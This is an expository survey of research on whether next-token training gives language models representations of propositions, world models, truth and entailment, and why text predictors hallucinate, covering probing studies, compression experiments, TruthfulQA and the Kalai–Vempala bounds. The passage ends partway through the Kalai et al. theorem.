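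A model without search cannot check its answer against an outside source, as a student who doubts a figure can by reopening an atlas. It can only compute again from the same weights.

### Does a model represent propositions?

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that the real defect of current models is that they have no proper representation of propositions, and that the debate about grounding words overlooks this. Truth belongs to propositions, so a sentence can be false even if every word in it has the right meaning. For example, a model might learn "Danube" from one true sentence and "6,650 kilometres" from another about the Nile, then combine them into a false claim about the Danube's length.

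He defines a proposition by its role, as a discrete unit that can be true or false and can recombine with others. It must have a definite truth-value or probability, be possible to find and change without disturbing the rest, and be tied to a checkable state of affairs or a reliable stand-in such as a curated database. He argues that a system that is to produce only truths must represent truth, which requires representing the things that are true or false. He concludes that truth cannot constrain what models generate, because they represent tokens instead.

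His most concrete evidence comes from model-editing experiments. In one case he cites, researchers corrected a model's answer for the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek". The model then gave a lower probability to "Moscow" as the capital of Russia, whereas changing one entry in a database leaves the others unchanged.

The best objection to Mácha's argument starts from his own view that models do represent atomic propositions, the basic and mutually independent ones, but spread each across a vast number of vectors. If so, models lack separate, editable records, but his conclusion that truth cannot constrain generation does not follow. Before the edit, the model's scattered record of Russia's capital was good enough to make "Moscow" likely. Human memory probably does not keep one fact per cell either. The editing experiments show that facts are hard to change one at a time, which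 matters to engineers, but a fact that is hard to edit can still affect the answer.

Independence is also a doubtful standard. "The Danube is 2,850 kilometres long" excludes "The Danube is 2,580 kilometres long", so the two are not independent. Mácha mentions that Wittgenstein found this problem in statements of degree and eventually gave up on atomic propositions. Mácha keeps independence as an ideal for engineers, but a system that stored the two lengths as unrelated units would need another mechanism to stop it asserting both.

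The philosopher David Chalmers, whose views Mácha opposes, thinks researchers can attribute propositions to a model based on its behaviour and internal states, and he cites work that found factual associations in the middle layers. Mácha mistakenly responds that post-training creates these layers. Next-token training fits the weights of every layer, and the best-known experiments on stored facts used base models. Mácha also doubts that anyone could interpret a model as having beliefs, because the interpreter would need to find most of what the model says true. Whether a model meets that condition depends on how often it is right, and models are usually right about well-covered subjects such as national capitals.

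### From co-occurrence to vectors

Ackermann and Emanuilov's premise that embedding space contains only relations among tokens is about words, not propositions. It is plainly correct in one sense, because a text-trained model receives only token sequences. A toy corpus in which three nouns appear near three other words a total of 64 times can illustrate what such relations can encode.

| | flows | bank | orchestra | Total |
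|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | 20 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| Rhine | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| oboe | 2 | 1 | 13 | 16 |
| Total | 32 | 16 | 16 | 64 |

Raw counts mostly reflect how common a word is. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2 \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

For "Danube" and "flows" the ratio is (20/64) / (32/64 × 32/64) = 1.25, which gives a PMI of 0.32. Doing the same for every cell turns each noun into a vector with three entries:

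| | flows | bank | orchestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | 0.32 | 0.32 | −2.00 |
| Rhine | 0.32 | 0.32 | −2.00 |
| oboe | −2.00 | −2.00 | 1.70 |

"Danube" and "Rhine" now have identical vectors, although one word is twice as common as the other, and the vector for "oboe" is far from both. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that one version of word2vec, a widely used method for learning word vectors, implicitly does nearly the same thing. Given enough dimensions, the dot product of a word vector and a context vector equals their PMI minus a constant.

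The output of a language model has a similar form. Each logit is the dot product of the final hidden state $h_c$ for a context $c$ and an output vector $u_w$ for the token $w$. If the model matched the corpus perfectly, then

$$u_w \cdot h_c \;=\; \log p(w \mid c) + A_c \;=\; \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) + \log p(w) + A_c$$

where $A_c$ is the same for every token, and the PMI now uses natural logarithms. But $c$ here is the whole preceding text, which might be a page long, and not one neighbouring word. Most long contexts occur only once, so a model can't just tabulate which tokens follow them. It has to compute $h_c$ from parts that it has met before, and the useful question is what it computes along the way.

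Simple co-occurrence correctly groups the Danube with the Rhine in the toy vectors, but the vectors don't distinguish the two rivers or encode the length of either. A model with only these vectors would mix up facts about rivers in the way Ackermann and Emanuilov describe. Real corpora contain more contexts, and those in which "Danube" appears with "Vienna" or "2,850" make the two rivers' vectors differ.

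*I Predict Therefore I Am* offers a theoretical reason to expect text-trained representations to encode more than word associations. It assumes that hidden concepts generate the text and proves that, under certain conditions, the representations learned through next-token prediction approximate the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given that text. Because the theorem assumes that such concepts exist, it cannot show that they generate real text.

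### Boards, maps and dates

Board games make a cleaner test because researchers know the true state of the game at every move. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on about 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Each game was only a list of moves, and the model learned to predict the next move without being given the board or the rules. After training, only about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves.

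The researchers then trained probes to read from the hidden states whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misread about 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter for an untrained network. Since a probe can find information that the network never uses, the researchers also changed the hidden states so that the probe would read a disc as having the opposite colour. If the model used its internal board, its predicted moves should become legal for the altered position, and they mostly did. The set of predicted moves contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the intervention. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that even a linear probe works well if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

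An Othello transcript fully determines the position on the board, but ordinary text never describes the world so completely. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama 2, a family of general language models trained on such text. They fed the models tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the hidden states. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model explained about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places left out of its training data. Predictions were much worse for places within New York City. When a whole country was left out of the training data, the probe located that country's places less accurately, though still better than chance, so part of the success came from the probe rather than from a map already present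 in the model.

A map in the hidden states does not prove that a model has gone beyond co-occurrence. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan had already estimated the positions of the 50 largest American cities from the contexts in which newspapers mentioned them. Nearby cities share weather, roads and sports rivalries, so they appear in similar articles. This undermines the premise's contrast between relations among tokens and facts about the world. People write about a world that has a layout, and the relations among their words reflect it, so an embedding that encodes those relations can also encode facts about the world.

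The Othello result also goes further than the geography result in that the model has to work out each square's current state from the order of the moves. A fixed vector for a square could not record that state, because discs change colour during the game. Ackermann and Emanuilov's picture of a flat space of distances between tokens leaves out this computation.

### Where the recovered structure breaks down

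A probe may recover most of a map from a model that has no consistent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. One training set used shortest routes, another added noise to those routes to mimic traffic, and a third used random walks. The models proposed a legal next turn nearly every time, which looks like knowledge of the streets.

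Their tests compared pairs of journeys. If two journeys with the same destination have reached the same intersection, a model with a proper map should allow the same continuations after both. If they have reached different intersections, it should recognise which continuations are possible from one but not the other. The tests found no coherent map in any of the navigation models. When the researchers reconstructed street plans from the models' routes, the plans included streets running in impossible directions and apparent flyovers above other streets.

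The incoherence mattered once a journey departed from the model's own plan. In one case, forcing a random but legal turn at about 1% of steps cut the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two thirds. The model trained on random walks did better, probably because its training data covered many more unexpected positions. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games did well on the tests, while one trained on tournament games, in which good players avoid most of the possible positions, did badly.

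The loss function helps to explain the pattern. Suppose that two states of the world, A and B, are equally likely, and that a model's hidden state does not separate them. The model can then only predict the average of the two next-token distributions, which costs it

$$H\!\left(\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A)+H(p_B)}{2}$$

in extra loss. If a left turn follows with probability 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, the extra loss is about 0.10, and training will push the model to tell the states apart. If both distributions are the same, the extra loss is zero and nothing at that point in the text rewards a distinction. Shortest routes and expert games leave many distinctions with little effect on the next token, and random ones make more of them count.

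In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the orbits very accurately. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the forces acting on the planets. The force law that best fitted its answers made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled. In Othello, models tended to treat different boards alike when the boards allowed the same next moves.

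Legal moves in familiar settings are therefore weak evidence that a model has a complete map. Errors in the map are equally weak evidence that the model has no map at all, since the Manhattan models had learned enough about the streets for ordinary journeys. The same is probably true of factual questions. A model may answer common questions about the Danube correctly and still lack the structure to notice that an unusual question contradicts those answers.

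### When the text is enough

However good its representations, a model that sees only text cannot use circumstances that the text leaves open. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, expresses this limit by comparing two probability distributions. One gives the next token $X$ in view of both the preceding text $c$ and the relevant circumstances $Z$, such as the facts, the speaker's aims or the task. The other, which Corielli calls the marginal text-only law, averages over the circumstances that are compatible with the text:

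$$p_{\text{text}}(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(x \mid c, z)\; p(z \mid c)$$

Perfect next-token training would recover the second distribution. It is a full substitute for the first only if the circumstances add nothing once the text is known:

$$I(X; Z \mid c) = 0$$

The left side is the mutual information between the next token and the circumstances, given the text. It measures how much knowing the circumstances would improve the prediction on average.

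Corielli gives an example with two hidden regimes: in one, zeros and ones strictly alternate, and in the other, a fair coin decides each digit. In a slightly simplified version of his example, the regime never changes and both are equally likely at the start. After the prefix 0101, the alternating regime has a probability of 8/9, because the coin would have produced the last three digits with a probability of only 1/8. An ideal predictor therefore gives 0 as the next digit a probability of 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 0.94. If a coin is in fact producing the digits, the right probability is 0.5, so the predictor is badly overconfident despite having made no error of training or calculation.

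Corielli calls this false authority and proves that raising the temperature does not fix it, since a flatter distribution adds no information about the regime. An outside hint can help, but in this example a single hint that a coin is involved reverses the odds only if such hints are right more than 8/9 of the time and the model has learned to treat them as evidence.

But "false authority" describes only the unlucky cases. Of all the sequences that begin 0101, eight in nine come from the alternating regime, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated across them. Its uncertainty is 0.31 bits, compared with an average of 0.11 for an observer who knows the regime, and the difference of 0.20 bits is the mutual information in the condition above. The theorem shows that a calibrated predictor can be confidently wrong in a particular case, with nothing in the text to reveal it, but not that text predictors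 are generally overconfident.

The condition helps separate factual questions that earlier text can answer from those that need a current observation. The words that follow "The length of the Danube is about" depend on the river's length, which barely changes and which reliable writers report similarly. Seeing the river would hardly improve the prediction. The words that follow "The water level at Vienna this morning is" depend almost entirely on a gauge reading that the prefix does not contain and older text cannot replace.

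A model may also fail to give an obscure person's birthday, but for a different reason than with the water level. If people who wrote about her usually got the date right, the ideal text-only law would put most of its probability on that date given only her name in the prompt. A model that saw no text stating her birthday, or only one, has not learned this part of the law.

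## Whether predicting text favours true statements over false ones

If half the texts on a question give the right answer and the other half all give the same wrong one, an ideal next-token predictor assigns each answer a probability of 0.5. Any preference for the truth must therefore come from the ways real models fall short of the ideal. They have limited capacity and a finite corpus, and they often do better by learning a rule than by memorising individual answers. True answers may follow rules more often than false ones.

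### Truth as the shorter description

An efficient code uses $-\log_2 q$ bits for a token with probability $q$, so lowering the loss also shortens the encoded corpus. In this sense next-token training is a form of compression, and true statements should compress well because they share structure. One rule for multiplication gives the right answer to every problem. Random mistakes follow no rule, so a compressor has to record each one separately. If each of 5,000 problems allows 12 different mistakes, recording which one occurs takes about 3.6 bits per problem, or about 18,000 bits in total.

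A consistent mistake takes far fewer bits to encode than scattered errors. A pupil who always expands $a(b+c)$ to $ab+c$ follows a rule about as short as the correct one, and a compressor needs to store that rule only once. The compression hypothesis therefore predicts that training will favour truth over scattered errors but not over a coherent false system.

This argument easily explains why a model would give little probability to any particular random mistake. It is less clear why the model would give all mistakes together a probability below 0.5, when half of all solutions are wrong. A model could learn both the correct rule and this error rate, then give the correct answer 0.5 and spread the other 0.5 over the possible mistakes. For a problem it had never seen, that would be the best available prediction.

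### Counting all the wrong answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested the hypothesis by training small transformers from scratch on contradictory mathematics. His main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition the wrong solution contains a random error, and in the other it follows a single false rule for that type of problem.

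The usual way to score such a model is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This comparison is misleading when an error can take several forms. Suppose the problem is 14 × 3 and the possible wrong answers are 41, 45 and 52. A model that has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong might give 42 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.167. The correct answer is then three times as probable as any single wrong answer, even though the model is as likely to give a wrong answer as the correct one.

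Krestnikov's alternative adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that his error generator can produce:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

Three imaginary models show the difference:

| Model | Correct answer | Each of three wrong answers | Share against one wrong answer | Summed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the frequencies | 0.50 | 0.167 | 75% | 50% |
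| Favours truth | 0.60 | 0.133 | 82% | 60% |
| Favours falsehood | 0.40 | 0.20 | 67% | 40% |

The pairwise comparison favours the correct answer in all three cases, even when the model gives most of its probability to errors. The summed share is 50% for a model that matches the frequencies, no matter how many forms the errors can take.

On this measure the preference for truth turned out to be small:

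| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Random errors: summed share | One false rule per problem type: summed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models favoured the correct solutions over random errors. Small models also assign some probability to strings that never occurred in training, so their low scores don't show a preference for falsehood. Even after training on a corpus with no errors, a 3.5-million-parameter model scored only 64.1% on a similar measure, while an 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%. On a second corpus, in which each problem came with either a correct or a wrong solution, the preference for correct solutions appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at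 86 million.

The 59% could still be slightly too high, because the sum covers only the errors that the generator can produce and leaves out any probability that a model gives to other wrong answers.

### False rules that survive training

The models did not favour true solutions over those from the coherent false rules at any size. Their shares fell slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were shorter and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

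The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, but Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim. Part of the evidence came from replacing one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem. This raised the proportion of pairs in which the correct solution was more probable from 47% to 79%. However, the correct solution's summed share, which adds the probabilities of the wrong answers together, barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The gain in pairs came entirely from dividing the same probability between two wrong answers.

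In another experiment, the false rule changed a product by adding an offset from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. As the table grew, the 86-million-parameter model's share for the correct answer rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all the answers the table could produce. Krestnikov no longer treats compression as a mechanism he has measured, only as a motivation for the work.

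An exception to the main result in the same experiment suggests that consistency alone does not guarantee that a falsehood survives. When the table had only one number, the false rule was perfectly consistent, yet the correct answer received more than half of the probability at every size. This rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

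A further experiment asked whether it matters that the model can predict which error will occur. Each wrong answer again used an offset, from a fixed list of ten, and digits in the problem determined which one. The models had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and Krestnikov tested them on problems they had not seen. These are the results at 474 million:

| What determines the wrong answer | Summed share of the correct answer |
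|---|---|
| A random draw | 54.9% |
| One consistent rule | 49.9% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| The sum of two last digits | 49.2% |
| The sum of three last digits | 48.8% |

When a single digit determined the error, the correct answer's share fell below half at every size tested. The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the selected error, roughly 43% of the total against 24%, which is about 65% when only those two answers are compared. The other errors had the remaining third. A model that had learned the selection rule perfectly would have given those other errors almost no probability, so these models may have only partly learned it. They may also have been weaker at arithmetic, since the models in different conditions trained on different problems.

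Scattered errors affect the generated answers a user sees less than they affect the total probability of a correct answer. Greedy decoding can produce a correct answer that has only 40% of the probability if the other 60% is divided among many errors. The 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on coherent errors.

### False statements near other false statements

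Nothing in Krestnikov's corpora shows whether a given solution is reliable. Ordinary documents often contain such evidence because false claims tend to appear together. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that because of this clustering, separating true statements from false ones helps a model predict the next token.

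Their toy corpus consists of four-token sequences such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability $\rho$ both capitals are correct, and otherwise both are random. Once a model has memorised the capitals, it can use the first pair to decide how much to trust its memory for the second. With many possible capitals, the reduction in loss on the last token approaches

$$-\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

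This is 0.69 when half the sequences are true and 0.056 when 99% are.

The mechanism they found in a one-layer transformer compares what the model has stored with what it has just read. Let $g(x)$ be the correct capital of country $x$, let $e$ stand for the vectors that represent tokens in the input, and let $u$ stand for the vectors that raise the scores of tokens in the output. After a country $x$ and a capital $y$, the attention layer adds a vector proportional to

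$$-\alpha_1 e_x + \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} + \beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

where $g^{-1}(y)$ is the country to which $y$ belongs and the four coefficients are positive. After "France Paris", the first two terms both involve France and have opposite signs, and the last two both involve Paris and have opposite signs. They partly or wholly cancel. After "France Rome", the terms involve France, Italy, Paris and Rome, so nothing cancels and the vector is longer.

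The next step in the network, normalisation, divides the whole hidden state by its length. Suppose all four coefficients are 1, and the signal for "Tokyo" after "Japan" has length 1 and is at right angles to the other terms. Normalisation leaves the signal at length 1 after the true pair but shrinks it to about 0.45 after the false pair, where the hidden state has length $\sqrt{1+4}$. The model therefore predicts "Tokyo" with more confidence after a true pair. Without normalisation, no linear classifier could separate true from false pairs in this model.

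When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a version with learned embeddings and attention on sequences that were 99% true, it memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches. A linear separation between true and false appeared only after about 7,500. It still appeared when 99.9% of the sequences were true, but not when all of them were. That makes sense, because recognising falsehoods that never occur does not lower the loss. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences also memorised first and developed the linear separation later.

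The researchers also tested the language model Llama-3-8B on sentences about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a vector pointing from the average hidden state for false sentences towards the average for true ones tended to raise the probability of the correct answer again. This suggests that the model uses some distinction between true and false sentences when it predicts, although it may compute it differently from the toy model.

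The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In about 2,900 news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place also contains a "certain-false" event, so the figure may reflect denials more than errors.

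Even if the hypothesis is right, the mechanism does not remove falsehoods from the output. It lowers the loss by making the model less likely to state a memorised fact after a false statement, which helps it imitate unreliable documents. This may partly explain how models respond to a false premise, such as that Galileo taught Aristotle. In the toy model, "true" also means only "usual in the training data", so an error that most writers repeat would count as true.

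### What follows from what

Prediction could also teach a model how statements are logically related. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that under certain assumptions the probabilities of texts are enough to determine which sentences entail which others.

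Their simplest theorem imagines speakers who pick at random among the sentences they believe. Then $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

so a speaker who has said $x$ is as likely to say $y$ next as to repeat $x$. Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two, and speakers can say "no cats", "at least one" or "two". "Two, at least one" and "two, two" both have a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, so "two" entails "at least one". The reverse fails because "at least one, two" has a probability of 1/12 and "at least one, at least one" has a probability of 5/12.

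Real speakers try to be informative and brief. The main theorem models them as choosing a text $z$ in situation $w$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha I(z;w) - c(z))$, where $I$ is the information the text gives a listener, $c$ is the cost of producing it, and $\alpha$ sets how much the information counts. Entailment then holds exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

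where \$ marks the end of the text. The right side compares saying $y$ again with stopping. Repetition conveys nothing new, so if $y$ is just as unlikely after $x$, it conveys nothing new there either, and $x$ must entail it.

The theorem assumes that the probabilities are known perfectly and that speakers treat repetition as useless. Merrill and colleagues later found another gap, because a sentence that nearly contradicts the first can also satisfy the equation. Estimating the probabilities by counting would take about 10 billion sentences for four-word sentences and ten million times as many for ten-word ones. In a tiny artificial language with three possible situations, a trigram model learned enough to distinguish entailed sentences from others better than chance.

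Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then applied the test to real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It detected entailment well above chance on several standard datasets, and generally did better with models that predicted text better. But entailed sentences were usually more likely to follow, whereas the theorem predicts that they are less likely. People repeat themselves for emphasis and end arguments with conclusions that the reader could have drawn. In samples from books, Wikipedia, news and reviews, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the preceding ones. The researchers estimated that speakers who avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000.

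These results weaken the claim that prediction captures only which words occur together, because the probabilities also reflect logical relations between sentences. Such relations can help a model stay consistent but do not determine which statements are true. The theorems require speakers to say what they believe, and a corpus written by sincere believers in a flat Earth would meet that requirement as well as one written by astronomers.

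### Misconceptions that many people repeat

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They were looking for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that the training text makes likely. GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123 is a different sort of error. Better prediction of the training text should correct it, but could make imitative falsehoods more common.

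The results at the time fitted this expectation. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest gave the answer that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues counted any answer without a false statement as truthful, so some of the small models' advantage came from uninformative answers.

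They also selected more than half of the questions by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 model and dropping those it consistently got right. But a separate family of models that wasn't used in the selection showed the same trend. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, so odd phrasing cannot explain most of the errors.

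*New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reports that the trend seems to have reversed, with scores now rising with size even for base models. It also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was probably close to human performance. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training raises scores considerably. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compares models of different sizes within 14 families and finds that reasoning and TruthfulQA scores moved in opposite directions among small models and together among large ones. In two families trained on curated data, the scores did not move in opposite directions at any size tested.

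The 2021 prediction that models would repeat more misconceptions as they got better at imitating text was too simple. The web contains many pages that correct popular myths, and a larger model may be better at recognising that a question about broken mirrors is likely to come from such a page. Later training corpora may also include discussions of TruthfulQA. Neither explanation requires the model to have a general preference for truth.

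Scores on the multiple-choice versions are also hard to interpret. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators replaced that version with a choice between two answers, though they found little sign that models had exploited the weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that scores 68.9% on the two-answer version, also without seeing the questions, by using six features of style such as length and hedging. For example, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

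The benchmark still illustrates that an answer can be coherent without being true. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a measure of similarity between vectors had an AUROC of 0.365 for picking out the true answers, and a trained entailment classifier had 0.311. Both are below chance, so these measures tended to favour the false answers. The answers' style may partly explain this, since a short, confident myth often looks like a better reply than a hedged correction.

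### Which falsehoods prediction filters out

Training suppresses errors most easily when they disagree with one another. Krestnikov paired each correct solution with four different random errors, and the 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct one 36% of the probability, although its frequency was only 20%. In ordinary text, arithmetic slips, misprints and misremembered details often vary in the same way. People who get a date wrong tend to give different wrong dates, while those who get it right all give the same one.

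Models can still favour false statements when the errors are shared. Small models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when solutions following a coherent false rule made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%. Models also failed to filter out a consistent substitution in Wikipedia paragraphs, where every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Popular myths, errors copied by many sites and false doctrines that followers apply consistently are closer to these cases.

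A model can also learn both a true and a false version of a claim if the context shows which is likely to come next. For example, it can learn to predict the true version on a medical site and the false one on a site selling crystals. Post-training can make the model favour the medical site's answer, but next-token prediction rewards it for predicting each version where that version is likely to appear.

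All of this depends on the corpus containing several statements about the same thing, or a rule that links it to other things. If only one document mentions a person's birthday and it gives the wrong date, no other document contradicts it.

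## Why facts seen only once lead to errors

If many of the birthdays in a corpus each appear in only one document, many other birthdays probably appear in none. Statisticians can quantify this relationship, and several recent theorems use the result to calculate how often a model trained only to predict text must make facts up.

### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

Imagine a corpus of ten sentences, each giving one person's birthday:

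| Person | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 4 |
| Marie Curie | 2 |
| A baker, a nurse, a carpenter and a bus driver | 1 each |

Four of the ten sentences are about someone who appears in no other sentence, so the singleton rate is 0.4. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses this rate as the probability that the next sentence from the same source will be about someone new. That probability is called the missing mass, which is the total probability of all outcomes not in the sample.

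To see why this works, take one of the ten sentences away at random and check whether the other nine mention the same person. In four cases out of ten they don't, so a tenth sentence was news to someone who had read the other nine 40% of the time. An eleventh should be news about as often. If the source mentions person $i$ with probability $p_i$, the averages over many corpora of $n$ sentences are

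$$\text{singleton rate: } \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \qquad \text{missing mass: } \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

and the two never differ by more than $1/n$.

Ten sentences are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a million sentences, the estimate falls within about 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass with 99% probability for any source, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in their proofs.

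A larger corpus may or may not close the gap. Suppose that half of a source's birthday sentences are about one celebrity and the other half are divided evenly among 1,000 private people. After 1,000 sentences the missing mass is about 30%, and after 10,000 it is about 0.3%. But there are far more than 1,000 people, meetings and meals in the real world. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that when a few things are very common and a great many are rare, a constant share of them often appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which can turn a repeated fact into one that appears only once.

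### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes documents without a prompt. Each document contains at most one "factoid", a plausible piece of information that may be true or false, such as that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. For any training method and $n$ training documents, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{true factoids}}{\text{false factoids}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

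The last term is only 0.007 for a million documents. The proof relies on four assumptions about the facts and the text:

| Assumption | What it requires | How real text departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| One factoid per document | Facts come separately and do not overlap | A biography contains dozens of connected facts |
| Good training data | Every document is true and comes independently from one unchanging source | The web has errors and duplicates, and the world changes |
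| More false than true | False factoids vastly outnumber true ones | A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer |
| Regularity | Given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency | Some people eat the same lunch every day |

The regularity assumption makes the facts arbitrary, so nothing in the training data helps a model guess a lunch it doesn't mention. The bound does not apply to arithmetic, because a model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version of the bound for milder departures from regularity, with a larger correction.

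To measure miscalibration, they sort the factoids into groups to which the model gives similar probabilities, then average the source's true probabilities within each group. Miscalibration is the largest difference, for any set of factoids, between the total probability the model gives the set and the total based on these averages. A perfect copy of the source and a useless model that gives every factoid the same probability both score zero. The measure applies to facts, not tokens. Old trigram models were well calibrated token by token but hallucinated little because most of their output was gibberish.

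The proof has three main steps:

1. By the Good–Turing estimate, new documents from the source would state unseen facts about as often as the singleton rate.
2. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen factoids, taken together, about that much probability.
3. Only a tiny share of the unseen factoids are true, and nothing in the training data picks them out, so nearly all of this probability falls on false ones.

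Let $g$ be the model's distribution, $U$ the set of unseen factoids, $F$ the true ones and $H$ the false ones. Then

$$g(H) = g(U) - g(F \cap U) \approx \text{missing mass} - \text{almost nothing}$$

If half of the lunches in the corpus appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports.

Kalai and Vempala also show that their lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be raised much, by describing a training method that nearly meets it. The method lists every factoid in the training data. It divides a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly among the factoids not on the list, and the remaining probability evenly among those on it. The resulting model is almost perfectly calibrated with high probability, and its hallucination rate is at most the singleton rate.

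This imaginary model has a complete record of its training data, so it distinguishes perfectly between facts it has seen and facts it has not. It still fabricates, because predicting the source well requires giving some probability to unseen facts. The regularity assumption only rules out distinguishing unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. The theorem therefore supports the critics' expectation that a text predictor will invent details missing from its data, but not their premise that nothing inside it indicates that they are missing.

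The imaginary model also gets the singletons right. All its errors concern facts that appear nowhere in its training data, and the singletons only indicate how many such facts there are. A real network may also forget or garble a fact it has read once, but the bound does not measure this separate source of error.

The bound is too weak to be very useful for birthdays. Each true date has 364 false alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the guaranteed minimum is zero unless more than 82% of the training examples are singletons. A later theorem removes this weakness.

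### Judging an answer and generating one

Kalai and colleagues published the later theorem as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. It also covers models that are asked questions and can answer "I don't know". They relate generating answers to the simpler task of deciding whether a given answer is valid, and show that a model that would do badly at the simpler task must also generate errors.

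The test set for this task is half valid answers, drawn from the error-free source of the training data, and half wrong answers chosen at random. Any language model can act as the classifier. If each question has at least $K$ plausible wrong answers, the classifier accepts an answer when the model gives it a probability above $1/K$ and rejects it otherwise. The theorem, which holds for every model, is

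$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid?}} - \frac{k}{K} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates a wrong answer, $\text{err}_{\text{valid?}}$ is the classifier's error rate, and $k$ is the largest number of valid answers to any question. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the source give to $T$, the set of all question–answer pairs that the classifier accepts.

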